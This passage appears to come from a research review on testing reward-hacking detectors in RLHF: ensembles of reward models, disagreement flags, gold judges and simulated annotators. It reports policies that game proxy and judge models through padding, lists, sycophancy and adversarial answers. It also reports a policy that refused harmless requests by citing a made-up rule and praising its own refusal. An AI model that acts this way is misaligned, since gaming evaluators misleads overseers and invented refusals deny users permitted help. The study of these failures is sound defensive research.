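Coste and colleagues rebuilt the setup with open models to test whether disagreement among reward models could prevent overoptimization. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold reward model, from the feedback simulator AlpacaFarm, had 7 billion. In some experiments they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

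The five proxies in their standard ensemble differed only in the random starting values of the final scoring layer and in the order of the training examples. Besides taking the plain average of the five scores, Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious ways to combine them. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, and the variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the average:

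$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)^2.$$

Here *k* is the number of proxies, *R̄* is their average score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Invented scores for three answers, with λ = 0.5, show how the rules behave.

| Scores from the five proxies | Average | With variance penalty | Worst case |
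|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the first row, one proxy scores a mediocre answer too high, and both rules correct for it. In the second, one proxy scores a good answer too low. The variance is the same, so the answer receives the same penalty, and the worst-case rule ranks it no higher than the mediocre one. Neither rule lowers the score in the third row, which could be an excellent answer or an exploit that works on all five proxies.

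On average, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a typical single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Plain averaging also improved the gold reward, but it overoptimized with the noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the gold reward.

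With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their plain average, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. So the penalty led the policy to avoid answers on which the proxies disagreed, but the results don't show how many of those answers were bad.

### From average reward to a false discovery rate

The average gold reward can rise even when a large share of the penalties are mistaken. Suppose the penalty steers the policy away from 100 answers. Twenty are exploits, each 5 gold points worse than its replacement, and the other 80 are each half a point better than their replacements. Replacing the exploits adds 100 points and replacing the other answers subtracts 40, so the average rises by 0.6 points per answer, although 80% of the penalties fell on the better answer.

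Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which show results that an average can hide. In the noisy best-of-n test, the ensembles raised average gold reward by up to 75%, but the answers chosen with the variance penalty beat those of a single proxy in only 58% of comparisons. In the other 42%, the single proxy's answer was at least as good according to the gold model. These win rates compare two finished policies and don't isolate the answers that the penalty rejected.

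The same setup could produce a false discovery rate for individual outputs in five steps:

1. Draw several SFT answers to each prompt and score them with the gold model, to show what the starting policy achieves on that prompt.
2. Measure the disagreement among the proxies on these SFT answers, and set the flag's threshold at a level that few of them exceed.
3. Collect outputs at increasing distances from the SFT policy, either by raising n or by saving the policy at intervals during reinforcement learning.
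4. Record each output's proxy score, its gold score and whether the flag marks it.
5. Sort the marked outputs into exploits, real improvements and neutral outputs, and report the shares separately for each distance.

The experiments already produce most of these numbers. For their best-of-n tests, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the proxies and the gold model, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips. The variance penalty is calculated from the proxies' disagreement on each answer. With 1,000 independent flagged outputs, the margin of error on a false discovery rate of 36% would be about 3 percentage points.

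The first step calls for several SFT answers because one can be misleading. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The n = 1 answer, which is just an SFT answer, is a confused passage about mussels with a gold score of −0.52. The n = 10 answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The n = 100 answer describes a tornado and has a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Compared with the single SFT answer, the tornado answer counts as a real improvement, although it doesn't solve the riddle and scores below the SFT policy's average over all prompts.

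Reporting by distance matters because the mix of outputs changes during optimization. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model scored the summaries that single reward models picked from 64 candidates above the SFT answer 85% of the time. Flagging those summaries at random would therefore flag an improvement 85% of the time. A disagreement flag is informative only if it does better than random flagging at the same distance, so researchers should report the rates for both.

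### How close published tests come

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) labeled comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on them with different random seeds. They then checked whether disagreement between the proxies predicted the gold score of individual answers. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring the share of flagged outputs from an ordinary training run that beat the SFT answer, but none of them reports that share.

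Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the proxies' disagreement and the quality of SFT answers, but a correlation of −0.70 for answers from a policy that they had trained to attack one of the proxies. They conclude that high disagreement helps to find bad answers, but that low disagreement is a poor guide to quality. They warn that penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise.

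The attack rewards a policy for answers that the first proxy scores above the SFT average and the second scores low. A filter then keeps only answers on which the proxies' disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT answers, so it is effectively a label-free flag. On the training prompts, 99% of the selected attacks had a lower gold score than the answer they were compared with, and 93% had a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below the SFT average.

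Those figures look like a false discovery rate of 1% to 7%, but the policy's training had pushed it toward bad answers. Even without the filter, 73% of the attacks passed the strict test. Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy against the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Only 8% of its answers had a higher proxy score and a lower gold score than the comparison answer, and under 3% passed the strict test. Many were good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

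The method from the previous section can roughly estimate the effect of this difference in base rates. The filter raised the odds of an attack being a strict failure about fivefold, from 2.7 to 1 up to 13 to 1. If it did the same for the overtrained policy's answers, only about 12% of the answers it flagged would be strict failures. The true figure could be quite different, because the two policies write different kinds of answers and the filter also chose the most disputed of four attacks on each prompt. But the 93% certainly can't be assumed to hold for an ordinary run.

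Disagreement alone was also a weaker signal than the headline results suggest. The attack gives extra weight to a low score from the second proxy. Without that weight, Bukharin and colleagues explain, the policy might find answers that both proxies score highly but to different degrees. When they removed it, only 16% of attacks passed the strict test. Some of the other 84% may still have been bad answers, but a disagreement flag should be expected to produce false positives of this kind.

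The apparent false-positive rate also depended on whose judgment served as the gold preference. In attacks on the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, human annotators judged 83% of the attacking answers worse than the alternative. The language model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 71% of cases, and Llama 405B in only 24%. If we treat the attacks as flagged outputs, the apparent share of wrong flags ranges from 17% to 76%, depending on the judge. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, since the annotators rated only 50 examples and a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fooled the language models.

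Other studies measure how well disagreement tracks error but don't turn it into a flag. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, using that model's labels. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42.

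Even a well-calibrated ensemble can show a low correlation between its uncertainty and its error. *POETS* (2026) includes a proof that, even if an ensemble's predicted variance is exactly right and its errors are normally distributed, the correlation between variance and squared error can't exceed 0.577, because the error can be small even when the variance is high. The ensembles in that work reached 0.47 to 0.50. Gleave and Irving used a different correlation and a different measure of error, so this ceiling doesn't apply to their 0.36. But even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would be very uncertain about many answers that it happens to score correctly, and flags based on uncertainty would include those answers.

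Reward models also disagree about answers that nobody suspects of being exploits. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten identically trained reward models scored the preferred answers in RewardBench, a standard test set. Their scores for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because comparisons depend only on score differences and each model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt. Subtracting the rejected answer's score removes this constant. The average variance then fell to 0.09 on reasoning questions but was still 2.37 on chat. A flag based on raw variance may therefore mark whole prompts on which the models differ only in these constants, so experimenters should remove them first.

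### Errors that reward models share

Besides disagreeing about good answers, reward models can agree about bad ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles performed poorly because every member started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining five models from scratch and fine-tuning each five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

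Separate pretraining made the reward models more diverse. When two of the 3-billion-parameter models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't. When choosing from 64 summaries, ensembles with separate pretraining picked one that beat the SFT answer 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85% for single models.

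But some exploits worked on every member. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the separately pretrained ensembles and found several changes that all the members rewarded:

- A general assistant put about half of its answers in list form, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled.
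- News summaries that the researchers trained for factual accuracy became very short and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

In each case, a disagreement flag would probably not have triggered. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close calls near the training data but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. The gold reward declines in that region, so the flag may be least sensitive where exploits are most common.

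The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) can differ even less. They share a single language model, so any flaw in it affects all ten, and each has only about 2,000 trainable parameters, in the final scoring layer.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, reinforcement learning with one reward model raised a Llama model's rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34% to 68%. Averaging several reward models lowered the rate only to 50%, and retraining the reward model on attacks found through disagreement, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, lowered it to 48%. The paper's explanation is that all the reward models had learned the same bias from their training data. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but it is plausible, because disagreement can't reveal a preference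 that every model has learned.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. In a simple case, the error of each reward model is a shared part *c* plus an individual part *u*, all independent of one another. With *J* reward models whose individual errors are equally variable,

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

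The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. Adding models reduces only the individual part of the average error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four models reduced error only as much as 1.5 independent models would have.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error, a counterpart to Moya and colleagues' result on monitors. Raising the true quality of some answers and lowering the shared error on them by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so detecting shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

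In the synthetic setup, the gold model is supposed to provide that measure. But the proxies learned from its labels, so if the gold model overrates some kind of bad answer, the proxies will learn to overrate it too. A policy that exploits this flaw will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement. The gold model makes this kind of error on the riddle. With n = 30,000, the chosen answer is a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scores at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gives "A sponge".

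If a flag catches exploits that the gold model overrates along with the proxy, its false discovery rate looks too high, as in the previous section's example. But a disagreement flag is more likely to miss these exploits, because all the proxies have learned the same mistake. The missed exploits then count as improvements, so the flag appears to catch a larger share of exploits than it does.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to real settings because reward models' errors are substantially correlated. They also note that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

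Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence that their main gold model, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, understated reward hacking. They repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single reward models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the SFT model.

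An independent gold model can introduce a different error. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the gold scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models, because it shifts the gap between gold and proxy by the same amount for every proxy. An experimenter could therefore blame the proxies for the gold model's errors. They propose using two gold measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the proxies' errors. The random errors then cancel when the experimenter compares the two sets of gaps, leaving only the proxies' error.

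Two such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab recommend sources that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate reward model. When they compared two reward models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems. It was −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models measured quality poorly, and it was impossible to tell which from the scores.

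## Tests in which a language model plays the human annotator

An off-the-shelf language model can also supply the gold preference, as PaLM 2 did for Eisenstein and colleagues. The model reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Because it wasn't trained on the proxies' comparisons, it doesn't necessarily share the proxies' mistakes. Researchers also use simulated annotators like this to produce the comparisons that train the proxy reward model.

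A simulated annotator can label training data too consistently, which leaves the proxy with few flaws for a policy to exploit. When a simulated annotator supplies the gold preferences, its biases can make exploits look like improvements.

### How AlpacaFarm imitates people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built the simulator from which Coste and colleagues later took their gold reward model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers and had it write two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. They collected preferences on these pairs both from crowdworkers, for about $3,000, and from prompted language models, for about a fiftieth of that price.

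The simulator has 13 annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples, and one GPT-4 annotator is told to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. To imitate people's inconsistency, the simulator replaces half of the training preferences with random choices, which flips 25% of all the training preferences. It does not add this noise when it evaluates finished models.

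In the first of two checks on the simulator, Dubois and colleagues compared single choices. The simulated annotators (without the flips) agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a further crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. They had dropped one crowdworker for agreeing with GPT-4 only about half the time, which slightly favors the simulator in this comparison.

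Second, they compared whole training methods by training models with several methods, once on simulated preferences and once on human ones. They then measured how often each model's answers beat Davinci003's, using simulated annotators to judge the first set of models and people to judge the second. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without ready-made models such as GPT-4, which were the same models in both rankings.

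### When the simulator is too consistent

Dubois and colleagues' result on overoptimization is the most relevant to testing flags. They optimized policies against three proxy reward models, trained on preferences from people, from the noisy simulator and from a single GPT-4 prompt. With the first two, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. With GPT-4, it kept rising throughout the range they tested. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers worked much better than PPO, but people preferred the PPO policy.

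The researchers suspected that inconsistent labels were partly responsible, because such labels make the proxy less accurate. They measured each source's variance, meaning how often one choice differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of the training preferences | Variance | Overoptimization | Human win rate of the PPO policy trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
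| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No (best-of-n only) | Not reported |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

The SFT model had a human win rate of 44%. PPO on the noisy simulated preferences did not improve that rate, while PPO on GPT-4's preferences raised it by 6 points. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a simulator that reproduces overoptimization more faithfully also produces worse policies. They recommend the noisy simulator for studying methods and the consistent one for training models that people will use.

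A test of a flag needs a realistic share of exploits, because the false discovery rate depends on the base rate. A simulator that is too consistent yields too few exploits, which makes the flag look worse than it is. With no exploits at all, even a good detector's flagged outputs are all false positives. A simulator that is too noisy makes the flag look better than it is by yielding too many exploits. In the earlier example, if 30% of outputs were exploits instead of 10%, the false discovery rate would fall from 36% to 13%.

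It is hard to tell which simulator gives a realistic base rate. The human variance of 0.35 is about midway between the simulator's values with and without flips, yet only the version with flips produced overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest of the rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%) that produced overoptimization. The simulator's resemblance to people in this respect is therefore partly by design.

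The flips also differ from human mistakes. Flipping labels with a fixed probability reverses obvious choices as often as close ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models the chance of a flip as a function of the two answers, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely when the options are close, which it calls more realistic. If people's mistakes lean in one direction, such as toward confident answers, the proxy could learn a specific flaw from them that it would not learn from fixed-probability flips.

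Consistent labels don't always prevent exploits, though. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, set to remove random variation. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then trained policies to maximize the smaller judges' scores. Whenever the smaller judge scored without reasoning first, the policy earned near-perfect scores from that judge while its scores from the gold judge fell. These runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, whereas PPO in AlpacaFarm ran for 390 and usually peaked within the first 80. GPT-4's labels might also have led to exploits in a longer run.

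Chance matters too, because a policy can only learn to exploit a flaw that it happens to find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the researchers built a judge that accepted any mathematics answer that lacked a box around the final result. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. Researchers who test a flag in a simulator should therefore report how many exploits each run contained.

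Newer judges differ a lot in consistency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models score the same answers ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges looked for the step at which an AI agent went wrong. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 gave the same answer in all three passes on fewer than half of the tasks, while judges from the GPT-6 generation did so on most. If that consistency carries over to preferences, a simulator built on a current model may need more added noise than AlpacaFarm did.

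### Ranking methods is easier than judging single answers

The 0.98 correlation doesn't show that the simulator can tell which flagged outputs are real improvements. A method's win rate averages over hundreds of answers (805 in AlpacaFarm), so many individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 65% of the time, whichever model wrote it. If a model's answers are truly better than the reference in a share *w* of cases, the judge reports

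$$0.65\,w + 0.35\,(1-w) = 0.35 + 0.30\,w.$$

If the judge is wrong on 35% of individual answers, models with true win rates of 30%, 50% and 70% would appear to have win rates of 44%, 50% and 56%. The differences shrink, but with enough prompts the judge's ranking of the models would correlate perfectly with the true ranking. A count of false positives, however, depends on the individual judgments, and the judge's mistakes may not cancel out on the flagged answers because they are an unusual selection.

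AlpacaFarm shows how an average can mislead when judge and policy share preferences. PPO on simulated preferences raised the win rate against Davinci003 from 37% to 47% according to the simulated evaluators, but human evaluators found no increase, as the table shows. If a detector had flagged answers from this policy, the simulated evaluators would probably have counted many more of them as improvements on the SFT answers than people would have.

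*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a study for which averages were enough. It covers methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so there was no proxy score to plot. The gold reward was each model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, which compared the model's summaries of 256 Reddit posts with human-written ones, in random order.

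The win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the SFT model, and the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Many runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. GPT-4's consistency did not hide the decline, because GPT-4 only evaluated the policies and people made the training comparisons. But with 256 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points, and the study did not test which individual summaries were exploits.

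Newer studies also find that a language-model judge can agree with humans on which output is better but not on how much better it is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred refined code to raw decompiler output, but the gap was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores. The comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three language models to check 28,402 chatbot responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. All three rated the responses people had preferred as more agreeable than the rejected ones. But one model marked 42.1% of responses as inappropriately agreeable, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet marked 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. If such agreement counted as an exploit, switching models could change the number of exploits by more than 3,000.

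### Biases that people share, and biases that they don't

People and simulated annotators share some preferences. When two answers in AlpacaFarm differed in length, people chose the longer one 62% of the time and the simulator 64%. People chose answers with lists 69% of the time and the simulator 63%. This similarity is useful for predicting human annotations but less helpful for finding exploits, because a policy can use the same shortcut on both people and the simulator.

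Training on simulated or human preferences increased the average length of answers from 278 characters to more than 600. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered that the German people did. The policy trained on simulated preferences wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", and the policy trained on human preferences wrote that Otto von Bismarck was its mayor. Dubois and colleagues said it was unclear whether training had made the models more truthful. A hurried person and a simulated annotator could both choose the longer answer, and a detector's flag on it would then count as a false positive under either gold preference.

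Dubois and colleagues found two other biases only in the simulator. It favored whichever answer came first in the prompt, and it favored answers from the same model that powered the annotator.

They dealt with the first, position bias, by randomizing the order of the answers. This removes the bias from an average, but position may still decide an individual verdict. Researchers who need labels for individual outputs can run each comparison in both orders and set aside those where the verdict changes. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which used judges to compare research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict in at least 80% on those criteria, but in only 72% to 76% on significance and clarity.

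A judge model's preference for its own writing is a problem when the SFT model was trained on answers that the judge wrote. The judge may then prefer the SFT answer to a better one in a different style. If the detector flagged the better answer, the judge will wrongly confirm the flag, and the measured false discovery rate will be too low.

The evidence is mixed on whether language-model judges favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which they did, but *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found no such leniency on legal research. Each judge in that study agreed with experts least often about models from its own provider. Experimenters therefore need to check their own judge for bias in either direction.

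### A correct flag that counts as a mistake

Bias toward length matters most for padded answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested it directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote decided which answer was preferred.

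Their example of padding starts with a short sentence saying that regular exercise is good for the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The padded version makes the same points in more than three times as many words, using phrases such as "cardiovascular system functionality".

Suppose the SFT model gives a short answer and the trained policy gives a padded one. The proxy reward model scores the padded answer higher because it is longer, and the detector flags it as a suspected exploit. People would choose the short answer, so the flag is correct. But the experiment's gold preference comes from a language model that tends to choose longer answers, and it picks the padded one. The experiment therefore counts the padded answer as a real improvement and the flag as a false positive.

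This error can make a good flag look worse than a bad one. Suppose flag A marks 100 answers, of which 80 are padded exploits and 20 are real improvements. The judge prefers 48 of the padded answers to the SFT answers and correctly recognises all 20 improvements, so it counts 68 wrong flags when there are only 20. Flag B also marks 100 answers, of which 50 have drifted off topic and 50 are real improvements. The judge rejects the off-topic answers and correctly counts 50 wrong flags. Flag B therefore looks better than flag A by the judge's count, although it makes 2.5 times as many mistakes.

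The share of 48 in 80 (60%) is invented but not extreme. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the padded version in about 60% of all pairs. The judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) disagreed most with the human majority on padding and vagueness. They chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The four reward models in the same study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons on average. For lists, they disagreed in only around 15%, because people usually liked the lists too. Judged by human preferences, a flag on lists is therefore more likely to be wrong than a flag on vagueness, and experimenters should report the two kinds of flag separately.

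### How closely current judges agree with people

GPT-4's early reputation as a judge rested on a higher rate of agreement with humans than AlpacaFarm's. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites agreement of more than 80% between GPT-4 and human preferences about chat assistants, similar to the agreement between people. It warns that this doesn't establish reliability in other areas, and recent measurements support the warning.

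Two of these tests concern expert judgement of research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared each of 100 pairs of outputs from models that assist scientists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, keeping only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly after discussing their disagreements. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people about advertising in chatbot answers and allowed ties. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a response broke a particular written rule.

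| Source | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | Not given |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | Not given |
| Baig and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 77% (estimate) |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* (ties allowed) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 44.0% |
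| *LLMAdBench* (ties allowed) | GPT-5.4 | About 50% | Not given |
| *EUDAIMONIA* (yes or no) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing does worse when ties are allowed. In the comparison of research ideas, most of the disagreement came from one side calling a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol and the human annotators gave opposite verdicts 10% of the time, the same rate as between two people.

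Still, agreement varies too widely for a single figure to describe how reliable language-model judges are. It was highest on the narrow question, where people and the judge were given the same written rule for what to look for. For open preferences, even a recent model can disagree with people on a quarter to a half of comparisons. An experimenter who uses a judge as the gold preference should therefore measure its agreement with people on the kinds of prompts and outputs used in the test.

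Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts slightly more than GPT-5.4 did, with a kappa of 0.726 against 0.715. But Gemini rejected more than three sound items for each bad one it accepted, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. If a strict judge supplied the gold preferences, it would reject some sound outputs that the detector had wrongly flagged. Those false positives would be counted as correct, and the detector would look more accurate than it is. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that length influenced three of its four judges, and warns that a judge's accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences.

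Adding more judges has not helped much. In *LLMAdBench*, the majority vote of eight models matched people about as often as the best single model did, and a small model fine-tuned on human preferences did better than the panel. In the study of research assistants, the majority of three judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone. One reason may be that judges share biases. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the judges fell into two groups by model generation, one that tended to blame early steps and another that blamed late ones or gave no answer. Agreement within a group therefore overstated how reliable the judges were.

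### Judging outputs that a policy has optimized

Most of these agreement figures come from ordinary outputs, but flags are meant for outputs that training has pushed toward high reward. Wang (2026) measured how a judge's errors change under this pressure in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang trained small policies to solve school mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, so it could accept a wrong solution that looked plausible.

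A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smallest policy's wrong answers before training and 86% later in training. Over 150 training steps, the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, but that share still rose from 16% to 47%. One wrong answer that it accepted was correct until the final step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

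Error rates measured before training would therefore have been far too low to correct the later labels. However, these judges supplied the reward, and training puts less direct pressure on a separate gold judge. Wang also used small models, and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a policy can also fool a separate gold judge. In a second set of runs, the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, having learned to do so from the gold judge's reasoning. This time the policies' gold scores rose throughout training. But when the researchers read the highest-scoring policy's answers, they found that it was refusing harmless requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it cited a made-up rule against such writing and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal.

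The gold judge kept giving these refusals high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a public creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A detector that flagged every one of these refusals would be right each time, but nearly all of its flags would count as false positives under this gold judge. A detector that missed them all would appear to have avoided those errors.

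The exploit seems to have worked on the gold judge partly because the smaller judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, policies trained with those judges still fooled them but got lower gold scores. This is a reason to use a gold judge unrelated to the proxy, although GPT-4.1's verdicts show that an unrelated judge is not always safe. The gold scores did not reveal the exploit, and the researchers discovered the refusals by reading the policy's answers. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected used the same strategy.

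## Labels from a list of known exploits, checked by small human audits

Researchers can't read every answer in a training run, but they can read a sample, list the faults that recur, and ask a language model to check the other answers for them. Miao and colleagues introduced this kind of labeling in 2024 to test whether outliers in their InfoRM reward model were exploits. Much the same team used it twice more in 2025, in the energy-loss paper and in an extended version of InfoRM. The labeling model has a narrower task than a simulated annotator because it checks one answer for specific faults rather than deciding which of two answers is better.

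### How InfoRM compresses an answer

An ordinary reward model can use anything in an answer that helps it fit the training comparisons, including accidents of wording. InfoRM restricts this. A language model first reduces the prompt and answer to a short list of numbers, typically 128, and a small network calculates the reward from that list alone. Random noise blurs each number during training, so small details tend to disappear. Training maximizes

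$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where *X* is the text, *S* is the compressed representation and *Y* is the human choice between two answers. *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors information that predicts the human choice, and the second penalizes any other information about the text. Miao and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.1.

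The argument is that such a representation keeps what people care about, so an answer that departs from human preferences will be far from the SFT answers. But a much better answer also differs from the SFT answers in what people care about, and the objective doesn't require bad answers to be far away and good ones nearby.

The compression may also keep some flaws that policies exploit. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the first term favors keeping it. But policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, so the compression seems to weaken this shortcut. A shortcut that predicts human choices more strongly could still survive.

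### Distance from the SFT answers

The extended version measures how unusual an answer is by its Mahalanobis distance from the SFT answers:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}.$$

Here *s* is the answer's compressed representation, and *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance matrix of the SFT answers' representations. The covariance matrix describes how widely those representations spread in each direction, and the formula measures distance in units of that spread. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 is half a standard deviation in the first direction and five standard deviations in the second.

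Miao and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with two simpler measures on a Llama 2 model. The answers GPT-4 labeled as exploits formed a separate group under Mahalanobis distance. They overlapped heavily with normal answers under straight-line distance, and nearly all answers scored close to zero under cosine distance. Miao and colleagues then found the same separation with Mahalanobis distance across four models and 15 sets of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of data. However, these tests also relied on GPT-4's labels.

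### What the 1% threshold guarantees

To find the distance that only 1% of SFT answers should exceed, Miao and colleagues assume that the SFT representations follow a normal distribution in every direction. The squared distance of an SFT answer then follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each dimension of the representation.

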